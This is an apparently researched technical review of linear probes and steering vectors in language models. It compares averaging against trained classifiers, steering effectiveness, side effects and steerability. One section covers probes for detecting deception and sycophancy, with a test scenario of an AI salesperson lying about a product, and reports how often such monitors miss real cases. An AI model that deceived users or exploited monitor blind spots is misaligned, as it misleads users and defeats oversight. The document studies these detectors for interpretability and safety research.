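Averaging ignores how much each axis varies within a class, whereas linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. In the first example above, tone varies within each class, which gives axis 2 a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If both axes also have noise with a variance of 0.04, the direction is

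(1/0.04, 0.6/0.20) = (25, 3),

which is parallel to (1, 0.12). The classifier has almost discarded the tone, because axis 1 is a much cleaner guide to the label.

If the noise on axis 1 has a variance of 1 instead, the direction becomes (1, 3), and the classifier relies mainly on tone. After the reversal, the gap between the class means is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so negative examples score higher on average than positive ones. The correction therefore helps when the model represents the concept with less noise than the accompanying attributes, and hurts when it represents the concept with more.

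Covariance also matters when the data are balanced. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where another feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Suppose truth moves the activation by (1, 0), the other feature adds (1, 1) times a random number with variance 1, and each axis has noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change truth makes. Linear discriminant analysis gives (1.1, −1), which uses axis 2 to cancel the other feature. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.75 for the difference of means and 0.95 for linear discriminant analysis.

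This improvement depends on axis 2 behaving the same way in new text. If the variance along axis 2 rose by 3 for an unrelated reason, the classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.67, while the AUROC for the difference of means would stay at 0.75.

Marks and Tegmark handle this by using two versions of what they call a mass-mean probe. If θ is the difference of means, Σ the within-class covariance and h an activation with the overall mean subtracted, the probability that a statement is true is

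σ(θ·h) for new datasets, and σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h) for held-out examples of the training dataset,

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. The version with Σ is linear discriminant analysis. They prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data from two normal distributions with equal covariance.

When a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the widest margin. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues that widest-margin classifiers tend to rely on simple features, and that whitening the activations before training can remove this tendency. After whitening, prominent attributes no longer have an advantage over others. On several benchmarks, whitening made probes substantially more robust without requiring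 anyone to identify the unwanted correlation beforehand.

Whitening can't be a complete remedy, though. Marks and Tegmark show that their corrected probe is equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking a difference of means, so the example with the direction (1, 3) is also a case in which whitening gives a worse result.

### Averaging against a trained classifier

The choice of data and the choice of method are separate, though easy to confuse. With either matched pairs or unmatched examples, a researcher can take the difference between the two class means or train a classifier. Changing which texts are paired doesn't change the difference between the means, so a study that gives both methods the same texts tests only the method.

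Marks and Tegmark ran such a test, writing one true and one false sentence for each city. They chose the false countries so that sentences ending in "China", for example, were no more likely to be true than others. Mass-mean probes transferred to other datasets about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers may have a small advantage when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) held out 20% of its statements and found that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which also seeks a wide margin, were more accurate than mass-mean probes.

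Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared the methods across writing styles. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all 1,000 combinations in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style.

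On textbook prose, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.776 and the difference of means 0.754. In the other three styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means, leaving both at about 0.68. The drop for logistic regression ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on how the researchers chose the layer, so a gap of 0.02 between the methods means little.

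The exception was clinical shorthand, the style least like the training text, where the difference of means did better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights made logistic regression depend too much on textbook prose. This seems doubtful, because a very strong penalty turns logistic regression towards the difference of means, so a weaker one would probably have increased the gap. A simpler explanation is that logistic regression fitted accidental details of its 800 training texts.

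With either method, the ranking of answers carries over to new styles of text more easily than the threshold does. For Llama-3-8B, the probability cutoff at which the logistic probe best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 1.00 for clinical shorthand and 0.04 for slang.

The relative merits of the methods also depend on what changes between training and testing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Each probe learned from Alice's easiest questions and then had to identify the true answer to Bob's hardest ones. The score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

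(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

A score of 0 matches a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and a score of 1 matches a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Method | Activation at the end of the prompt | Activations for both possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | not tested |

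At the end of the prompt, the difference of means and logistic regression were practically equal overall, since a difference of 0.01 here is about 0.003 in AUROC. But the difference of means generalised better from easy questions to hard ones, while logistic regression generalised better from Alice to Bob when difficulty did not change (0.81 against 0.76).

### Paired against unpaired data

Both methods score higher in the right-hand column of the table, which uses contrast pairs, but pairing was not the only change. The researchers appended each possible answer to the question, took the activation at the answer token instead of the end of the prompt, and joined the two activations into one vector twice as long. Any of these changes could account for the gain, which is only about 0.02 in AUROC for logistic regression.

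*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it keeps the type of classifier and the position fixed. It examines a common test of hidden reasoning, in which researchers probe the last token of a prompt for an intermediate result that the model never writes down. They take a failed probe as evidence that the model didn't compute the result. Merin checked whether probes at that token could detect something much simpler, a digit copied from the question.

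Merin took 77 arithmetic word problems and made 137 families from them, each containing ten copies of a problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. The standard probe, a form of logistic regression, classified each activation on its own. The minimal-pair probe was the same classifier, but Merin first subtracted the family's average activation from each member's activation. He tested both probes on identifying the digit in kinds of problem that were not in their training data, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

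The standard probe was right 12–27% of the time. The minimal-pair probe averaged 79–88% in three models and reached 92–97% in the fourth, Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers several times. Even with more training data, about 45,000 questions, the best standard probe reached only 52% in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and no more than 29% in the other layers tested.

The digit was hard to read because changing it had a small effect compared with changing the question. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies of a question was 5–7% of the spread between questions. Subtracting the average of the ten copies removes the question's contribution and leaves the digit's. Questions also vary a great deal along the directions that distinguish the digits, but Merin found about as much variation along directions computed from shuffled labels. The size of the change mattered more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing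 the digit with a random word had a larger effect on the last token, and the standard probe could identify the word 24–74% of the time.

Merin used the pairs to build a mass-mean probe from the average activation for each digit within the families and the covariance of the training prompts. The probe was right at most 26% of the time when applied to one prompt at a time. Subtracting even one other copy of the test question was enough for 65–90% accuracy, so most of the benefit of pairing came from having other copies to subtract. A probe that monitors new prompts would have no such copy, so minimal pairs can show that information is present without providing a usable detector for it.

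The result also doesn't show that the model computed anything. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence 99–100% of the time. If the last token's representation contains information about every input, a successful probe for an intermediate result may be detecting the numbers that determine it. Changing those numbers in a pair also changes the intermediate result, so the pair can't show which of the two the probe detects.

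### The case for labelled examples

Counterfactual pairs hold unwanted attributes fixed, but they usually come from one writer or one model, so any habit that accompanies the concept will affect every pair. This may have happened in the medical study by Mishra and colleagues. Their probe's AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, but by only 0.03 when the medical specialty changed within MedQA.

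Claude then rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as longer patient descriptions, like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.56. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.73. The probe may therefore have partly learned how Claude words right and wrong answers. Training on answers from many sources might reduce this reliance on Claude's wording, but adding more pairs written by Claude would not.

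In the larger models, the probe worked about as well on questions written by real people as on Claude's imitations of patients. On 84 medical questions that members of the public had posted online, its AUROC was 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 in Llama-3-8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 in the two smaller models. Claude still wrote the answers, so this test varied only the questions.

Training on more styles of text doesn't always produce a better probe. At a fixed layer, training on all four styles instead of textbook prose alone raised the AUROC on the other three by 0.06. However, with the best layer for each style, a probe trained on all four averaged 0.729, and one trained only on the patients' plain language averaged 0.728.

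Labels can matter more when the text is varied. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* compared a single template with a mixture of at least ten in one of its quirky models, based on Mistral 7B. With the mixture, the score of contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs without labels, fell from 0.67 to −0.01. The score of logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83, while that of the difference of means fell from 0.87 to 0.71. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that a trained classifier can still work under variation that disrupts simpler uses of pairs.

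A classifier can also make better use of some information than averaging does, as in the example where it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95. However, Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual loss functions. A classifier therefore needs some difference between the means, but that difference can be tiny compared with the noise around it.

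The classifier needs a good estimate of the noise to use a small difference, and a large collection of real text will usually give a better estimate than a few hundred pairs from a template. A researcher could take the difference of means from pairs and the covariance from ordinary text. Merin's mass-mean probe combined the two and failed, but a copied digit has an unusually small effect on the activation, so the combination might still work for concepts with larger effects.

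## Whether a direction that detects a concept also controls it

A direction's accuracy on new text shows how well it detects a concept. To use the direction for steering, we also need to know how adding it to the model's activations affects the output. Adding it may have no effect, or it may change the output in several ways at once.

### Detection, control and specificity

A direction detects a concept if its dot product with positive examples is usually higher than with negative ones. It controls the concept if adding it changes the model's output in the intended way. It is specific if adding it changes that concept without changing others. A direction can't be specific without controlling the concept, but otherwise it can have any one of these properties without the others.

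Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 1 in texts about women and 0 in texts about men, but later layers don't use it. The other two are always 0 in ordinary text. Raising the second would make the next word more likely to be female, and raising the third would make the next word more likely to be female and more likely to be French.

| Vector | Detects sex | Controls sex | Specific to sex |
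|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | yes | no | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | no | yes | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

The last vector passes every test, but the number that makes it a good probe does not contribute to the steering. Finding that a direction both detects and controls a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

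### Steering towards the truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) was an early attempt to make models more truthful by shifting their activations. It used labelled questions and answers to find a direction for factually correct statements in the open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the method fits a logistic regression probe to each attention head (one of several parallel parts of the attention step) and steers only the heads with the most accurate probes.

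The study compared three directions for steering those heads: the classifier's weights, the difference of means and a direction from contrast-consistent search. The difference of means worked best by a wide margin. The classifiers were useful for choosing which heads to steer, even though their weights were not the best vectors to add.

Marks and Tegmark ran a similar comparison on statements unlike those used to find the directions. The model read a few worked examples and then judged whether a new statement was true. Let PD be the probability it gave to "TRUE" minus the probability it gave to "FALSE". The normalised indirect effect of steering false statements towards the truth is

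NIE = (PD for steered false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements).

If PD is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.1 for steered false ones, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5, so steering covers half the gap between false and true statements. In a separate measurement of steering from true to false, the difference of means again had the largest effect, although logistic regression was the better classifier in the 7-billion-parameter model.

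A better detector can be a worse steering vector. Suppose a concept changes an activation by (2, 0.1), and the variance within each class is 4 for the first number and 0.001 for the second. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the direction (0.5, 100), which relies almost entirely on the less noisy second number. If the activations are normally distributed, the LDA direction has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the difference of means. But if later layers mainly use the first number, adding the LDA direction will hardly change the output.

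The scaling of the vectors can widen the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once would move the average of one class to the average of the other, as measured along that direction. Only the difference of means covers the full distance between the averages. In the example, the averages are 2.0 apart but only 0.11 apart along the classifier's direction, so the classifier's vector would be about eighteen times shorter. Some of the advantage of the difference of means may therefore come from changing the activation by a larger amount.

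### Swapping one component between sentences

Sentence pairs that test grammar are cleaner than pairs that test truth. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 linguistic tasks, using the Pythia family of open models. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Both sentences are grammatical, and they differ only in the number of authors.

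Instead of adding a vector of a chosen strength, they swapped one component of the activation between the two sentences. Let h_b be the activation for the sentence under test, h_s the activation for its partner, and a a direction of length 1. The new activation is

h_b + (a·h_s − a·h_b)a.

For example, let h_b = (1, 1) and h_s = (4, 5), as in the invented pair about the monarch. Swapping the component along a = (1, 0) for the partner's gives (4, 1) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The partner also determines the size of the change, so there is no strength to choose.

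Arora and colleagues scored each swap by how far it moved the log-odds from the original next word towards the partner sentence's next word. If a swap lowers the odds of "is" against "are" from 9:1 to 1:4, a factor of 36, the score is the natural logarithm of 36, about 3.6. At each layer they used the sentence position with the largest average effect, then averaged over the layers.

One of the seven methods, distributed alignment search, learns its direction by making such swaps. It starts with a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

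−Σ log P(partner's next word | sentence after the swap),

while the model's own weights stay fixed. The general method is not limited to one direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as learning an invertible transformation that divides an activation into a part for each variable and a remainder that doesn't affect behaviour. A researcher can then swap the part for one variable and reverse the transformation.

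*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found parts of a network's activations that perfectly matched two yes-or-no variables, one for whether two things were equal and one for whether one word entailed another. The entailment part could be broken down further into representations of the individual words, so a swap that changes a model's answer about entailment may work by changing which words the model represents.

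The table shows the results for the largest Pythia model tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues trained each method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others.

| Method | Effect of the swap | Effect minus the control task |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Difference between two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
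| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The control tasks replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, so the model had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". No rule of English links these words to the sentences, but distributed alignment search still found directions that produced them, which accounts for most of its lead. It even had an effect in an untrained model with random weights. After the control effect was subtracted, the linear probe did better than distributed alignment search in the six largest models.

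The linear probe also beat the difference of means in all nine models, the opposite of the result for truth. The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because for most of the models Arora and colleagues reported the better of two versions of it. They also swapped a component of the activation, whereas the truth studies added a vector. The poor result for linear discriminant analysis fits the invented example above. If its direction relies on numbers with little noise and a small gap between the classes, a swap along that direction will barely move the activation.

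### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studied whole written responses instead of the choice of the next word. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. The positive examples were responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and the negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary responses to separately chosen instructions.

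These examples are unmatched, and the two sets differ in author as well as concept, so a direction could partly represent GPT-4o mini's style. The detection test made style a less useful cue by including difficult negatives, also written by GPT-4o mini, that used a related word in a different sense. A classifier that only counted words still reached an AUROC of 0.914.

For steering, another model rated the responses on the same 0-to-2 scale as in the planted-topic study. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so it is low if any of them is low.

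| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high for steering. Length may again explain part of this gap. Wu and colleagues scaled each push by the largest score that the direction gave to any activation, so a direction with small projections got a smaller push. They tried 14 strengths for every concept, which would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

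The two rows for autoencoders are the clearest evidence that better detection need not improve steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break activations into many features without using concept labels. Choosing features by their AUROC instead of their written descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both tasks. It detected concepts as well as the others and steered much better, though still much less effectively than simply instructing the model.

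### Three behaviours in one model

The studies of truth, grammar and AxBench concepts used different models, data and measures, so their conflicting results are hard to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio compared the methods within one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using their counterfactual pairs for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy.

A text has many tokens, so they also had to choose how to combine them. They tried using only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and attention pooling, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily. They used the first two with both logistic regression and the difference of means, and attention pooling with logistic regression only, which gave five probes.

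Two test sets covered deception. In AI Liar (54 examples), an AI salesperson tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. Whether this is honest depends on what the system prompt says about the shirt. In Roleplaying (742 examples), the honest and deceptive answers differ, as when a student who has missed a deadline either admits to poor planning or invents a family emergency. The test for high stakes used 2,984 real conversations, and the test for sycophancy used false sums such as "18 − 12 = 5".

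| AUROC on new data | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best, while the difference of means detected sycophancy best. The result for deception comes mostly from Roleplaying, which supplied 93% of the examples. On AI Liar alone, the averaged difference of means scored highest, at 0.992, but its lead is uncertain because there were so few examples.

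A probe with an AUROC of 0.774 can still miss most high-stakes texts when few false alarms are allowed. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes texts, the best high-stakes probe caught 86% of the high-stakes requests written like its training data but only 5% of the real high-stakes conversations.

For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used the three directions that draw on all the tokens and added them across a block of five layers. They scaled each one as Marks and Tegmark had, then applied it at strengths from −2 to 2. Their main measure was the NIE, with the model answering "YES" or "NO" to whether a transcript showed the behaviour. They steered only the transcript's tokens. These are the values at strength 2:

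| NIE on new data | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, average | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.32 | near 0 |

By this measure, the difference of means steered best for deception and high stakes, and attention pooling steered best for sycophancy. For each behaviour, the other of these two methods detected best.

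The format of the sycophancy data may explain the reversal. The two replies in a pair share a template and differ mainly in the final answer. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference, whereas attention pooling can put more weight on the answer, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to a single answer token. The last-token difference of means, which was the best detector of sycophancy, might also have steered well, but Bajwa and Poesio did not try steering with it.

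They also steered the model while it wrote its own replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies per setting for the behaviour and for coherence, each on a scale of 1 to 10. On texts like the training data, the difference of means raised the high-stakes rating from 4.08 to 7.54, while the other two directions raised it to about 5.3. On real conversations, steering with the difference of means changed the model's judgements much more than its replies. The NIE was 1.34, but the high-stakes rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, and their coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92.

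For deception and sycophancy, the best method by rating differs from the best method by NIE. On AI Liar, averaged logistic regression raised the deception rating the most, from 2.12 to 3.54, but moved the NIE slightly in the wrong direction. For sycophancy, the difference of means at strength 1 raised the rating on false sums from 1.04 to 9.42, but its NIE was −0.92 and the replies were often incoherent. At strength 2, the replies became nonsense. Attention pooling, the best method by NIE, hardly changed the sycophancy rating at any positive strength.

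The NIE is also unstable when the model's yes-or-no answers barely distinguish the two classes. On the high-stakes texts that resembled the training data, the NIE for the difference of means ranged from −4.30 to 1.57. PD can only lie between −1 and 1, so the gap in the denominator must have been 0.34 or less. The ratings average only 24 replies, and nobody checked them against human judgements.

The choice of layers may have favoured the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio chose the detection layer by AUROC and the steering block by NIE. For deception, the best detection layer was layer 12 of 32, which fell within the best steering block, layers 11–15. For high stakes and sycophancy, the best detection layers were 20 and 19, but the best steering block was much earlier, at layers 6–10.

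They acknowledge that the sycophancy probes may still partly detect mere agreement. They also steered only texts that lacked the behaviour, so the results don't show how well these vectors suppress it. Their AUROCs are lower than those in earlier work on 70-billion-parameter models, which they attribute mainly to the size of their model. Size may not fully explain the gap. In results they cite from McKenzie and colleagues, the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 in a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is much smaller than the one between the 0.755 they report on the real conversations and McKenzie's 0.96.

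### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can steer a model in the same way, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of them represents the concept.

Their proof assumes that small changes to an activation h have a roughly linear effect on the logits. If J is the matrix that records how each logit responds to each number in the activation, adding α times v gives

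logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv.

If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding any multiple of n to the steering vector v leaves the output unchanged. In the three-number example above, (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) all steer equally well because the first number doesn't affect the later layers' output.

The proof also assumes that the network is smooth enough for J to exist and that some changes to the activation affect the output. Its most important premise is that such an n exists. A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in its activations, so J could map every direction to at least a small change in the output. J also changes with the prompt, so n would have to satisfy Jn = 0 for every prompt.

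Venkatesh and Kurapath used the variation in activations across 200 prompts to estimate how many dimensions have no effect on later layers. They found 57 to 63 effective dimensions, out of 4,096, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 dimensions, so most of the 4,096 would show no variation in any model. A direction in which activations vary little may also still affect later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that low-variation directions are the ones without effect.

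They then built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 contrast pairs each, in the Llama model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector barely changed how classifiers scored the outputs. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But a vector of length 1 may be a very small addition if the steering vector is much longer.

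In a separate test on logits, the added vector was as long as the steering vector. It moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was less than the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But the replacement changes the activation more, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart. If every direction had the same effect on the logits, the added vector would move them about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. In Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73, which gives no sign that the model ignores the added vector.

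The mean-difference vector and a principal component from the same pairs had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the classifiers scored outputs steered with each similarly, with Cohen's d below 0.27 in every case. This supports the argument only where both vectors clearly change the trait, because two vectors that have no effect would also give similar scores.

In other tests the differences were larger. Across 50 random directions, Cohen's d averaged 0.24 for politeness in Llama and 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen, both above the 0.2 threshold. In comparisons between different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to variable classifier scores, but greater variation would normally lower Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

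The experiments therefore don't establish that most of the activation space has no effect. The argument still holds if later layers ignore even one direction. Counterfactual pairs give a single vector, their mean difference, but it is computed from the activations alone, so part of it may help detect the concept without helping to steer the model.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Park and colleagues' theorem that steering leaves separable concepts unchanged applies only at the final layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering at earlier layers. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

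They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, including coding problems, complaints and borderline harmful requests. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to one behaviour's scores against the strength of steering the other. They then multiplied the slope by the range of strengths over which the text remained usable, which gave the total change in the first behaviour caused by steering the second.

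Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. The judge agreed closely with a second model, but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours that Ong and colleagues checked. The number of side effects is therefore less certain than the agreement between the two models suggests.

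Many of the side effects share a pattern. About 64% of the variation in the results lay along one axis, which runs from long, explanatory responses to short ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model can hardly become more thorough without becoming less concise. But differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant ones changed little when Ong and colleagues removed the main axis.

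Steering towards one concept can also increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of concepts with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever concept is steered. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% in the best of several modified versions. Low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

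Separate vectors for detection and steering can explain the asymmetry. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, and the probes for A and B are (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each steering vector raises its own probe's score by 1. Steering towards A also raises B's score by 1, but steering towards B lowers A's score by 1.

Ong and colleagues built their forecasts on this idea. They trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour a few layers after the point where they steered, and a matrix W to predict the later activation from the earlier one. They used only ordinary, unsteered text for both. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

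(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering vector.

The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects of behaviours left out of the fitting, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly forecast an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common of the two. The forecasts were less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily any steering changed the affected behaviour. Replacing Wvᵢ with the actual change in the later activation improved the correlations only slightly, so most of the remaining error came from the probes.

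## Why steering works for some concepts and inputs and fails for others

A steering vector that shifts a model's behaviour in the intended direction on average may still shift it the opposite way on many inputs. Early studies mostly reported averages, which don't show how often this happens. Later studies measured the effect on each input and found that reversals are common. Researchers have since looked for properties of the contrast pairs that predict whether a vector will be weak.

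### Steerability as a slope

Suppose a model must choose between two answers to a question, and only one of them shows the target behaviour. Its propensity for the behaviour is

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer).

When m is 0, the answers are equally likely, and when m is 2, the target answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the other (e² ≈ 7.4). To measure steerability, a researcher adds λ times the steering vector for several values of λ, records m each time, and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability. These are the results for two invented questions:

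| | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Question 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steering at λ = 1 changes the answer to question 1 to the target answer. It changes the answer to question 2 away from the target answer, which the model gave without steering. Inputs with a negative slope, such as question 2, are called anti-steerable. The model gives the target answer to one of the two questions with or without steering, although the positive average slope suggests that the vector works.

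A positive slope doesn't guarantee a different answer either. If m starts at −10 and the slope is 3, m is still −5.5 at λ = 1.5, so the model still gives its original answer.

### Forty datasets and two chat models

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this definition of steerability and applied it to 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most of the datasets come from a collection by Perez and colleagues, who had a language model write 1,000 questions for each behaviour. The questions cover political and religious views, personality traits, the desire for power or wealth, and what a model believes about itself. A typical question gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B.

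Tan and colleagues built each vector by contrastive activation addition from 40% of the questions, chose settings on 10%, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 chat model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers in each question.

In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions. The most steerable datasets, such as one on willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, usually had a single cluster of steerability scores around a high value. The less steerable ones, such as one on short-sighted choices, more often had two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero.

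A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain why steering fails on some datasets. Tan and colleagues steered at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen because these worked best for most datasets. They then searched all the layers again for the datasets with the worst results, and the best layer was almost always the same. Robertson and colleagues argue that vectors often seem to fail because the layer or strength is wrong, and this may still be true for the written responses they studied.

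Datasets that were more steerable in one model were usually more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues found similarly high agreement when they added a smaller Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset consists of both a concept and a particular set of questions about it, so agreement between models can't show whether the concept or the questions cause the failures.

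### The effect of the answer letters

Balancing the letters did not make steering equally effective for both. The vector worked better towards B in the dataset on neutral goals, and better towards A in a dataset on whether a model identifies itself as a language model. Many datasets also showed a difference between "Yes" and "No", usually in favour of "Yes". Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It affects the slope, whereas an ordinary preference for one letter affects the starting value of m, which a researcher can correct by adjusting the logits.

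A simple model shows how this bias can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose that steering raises the propensity for the behaviour by b, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by a. The slope is then

b + a when the target answer is A, and b − a when it is B.

If b is 1 and a is 1.5, the slopes are 2.5 and −0.5. The slopes form two clusters, and half of the questions are anti-steerable even though the vector promotes the behaviour.

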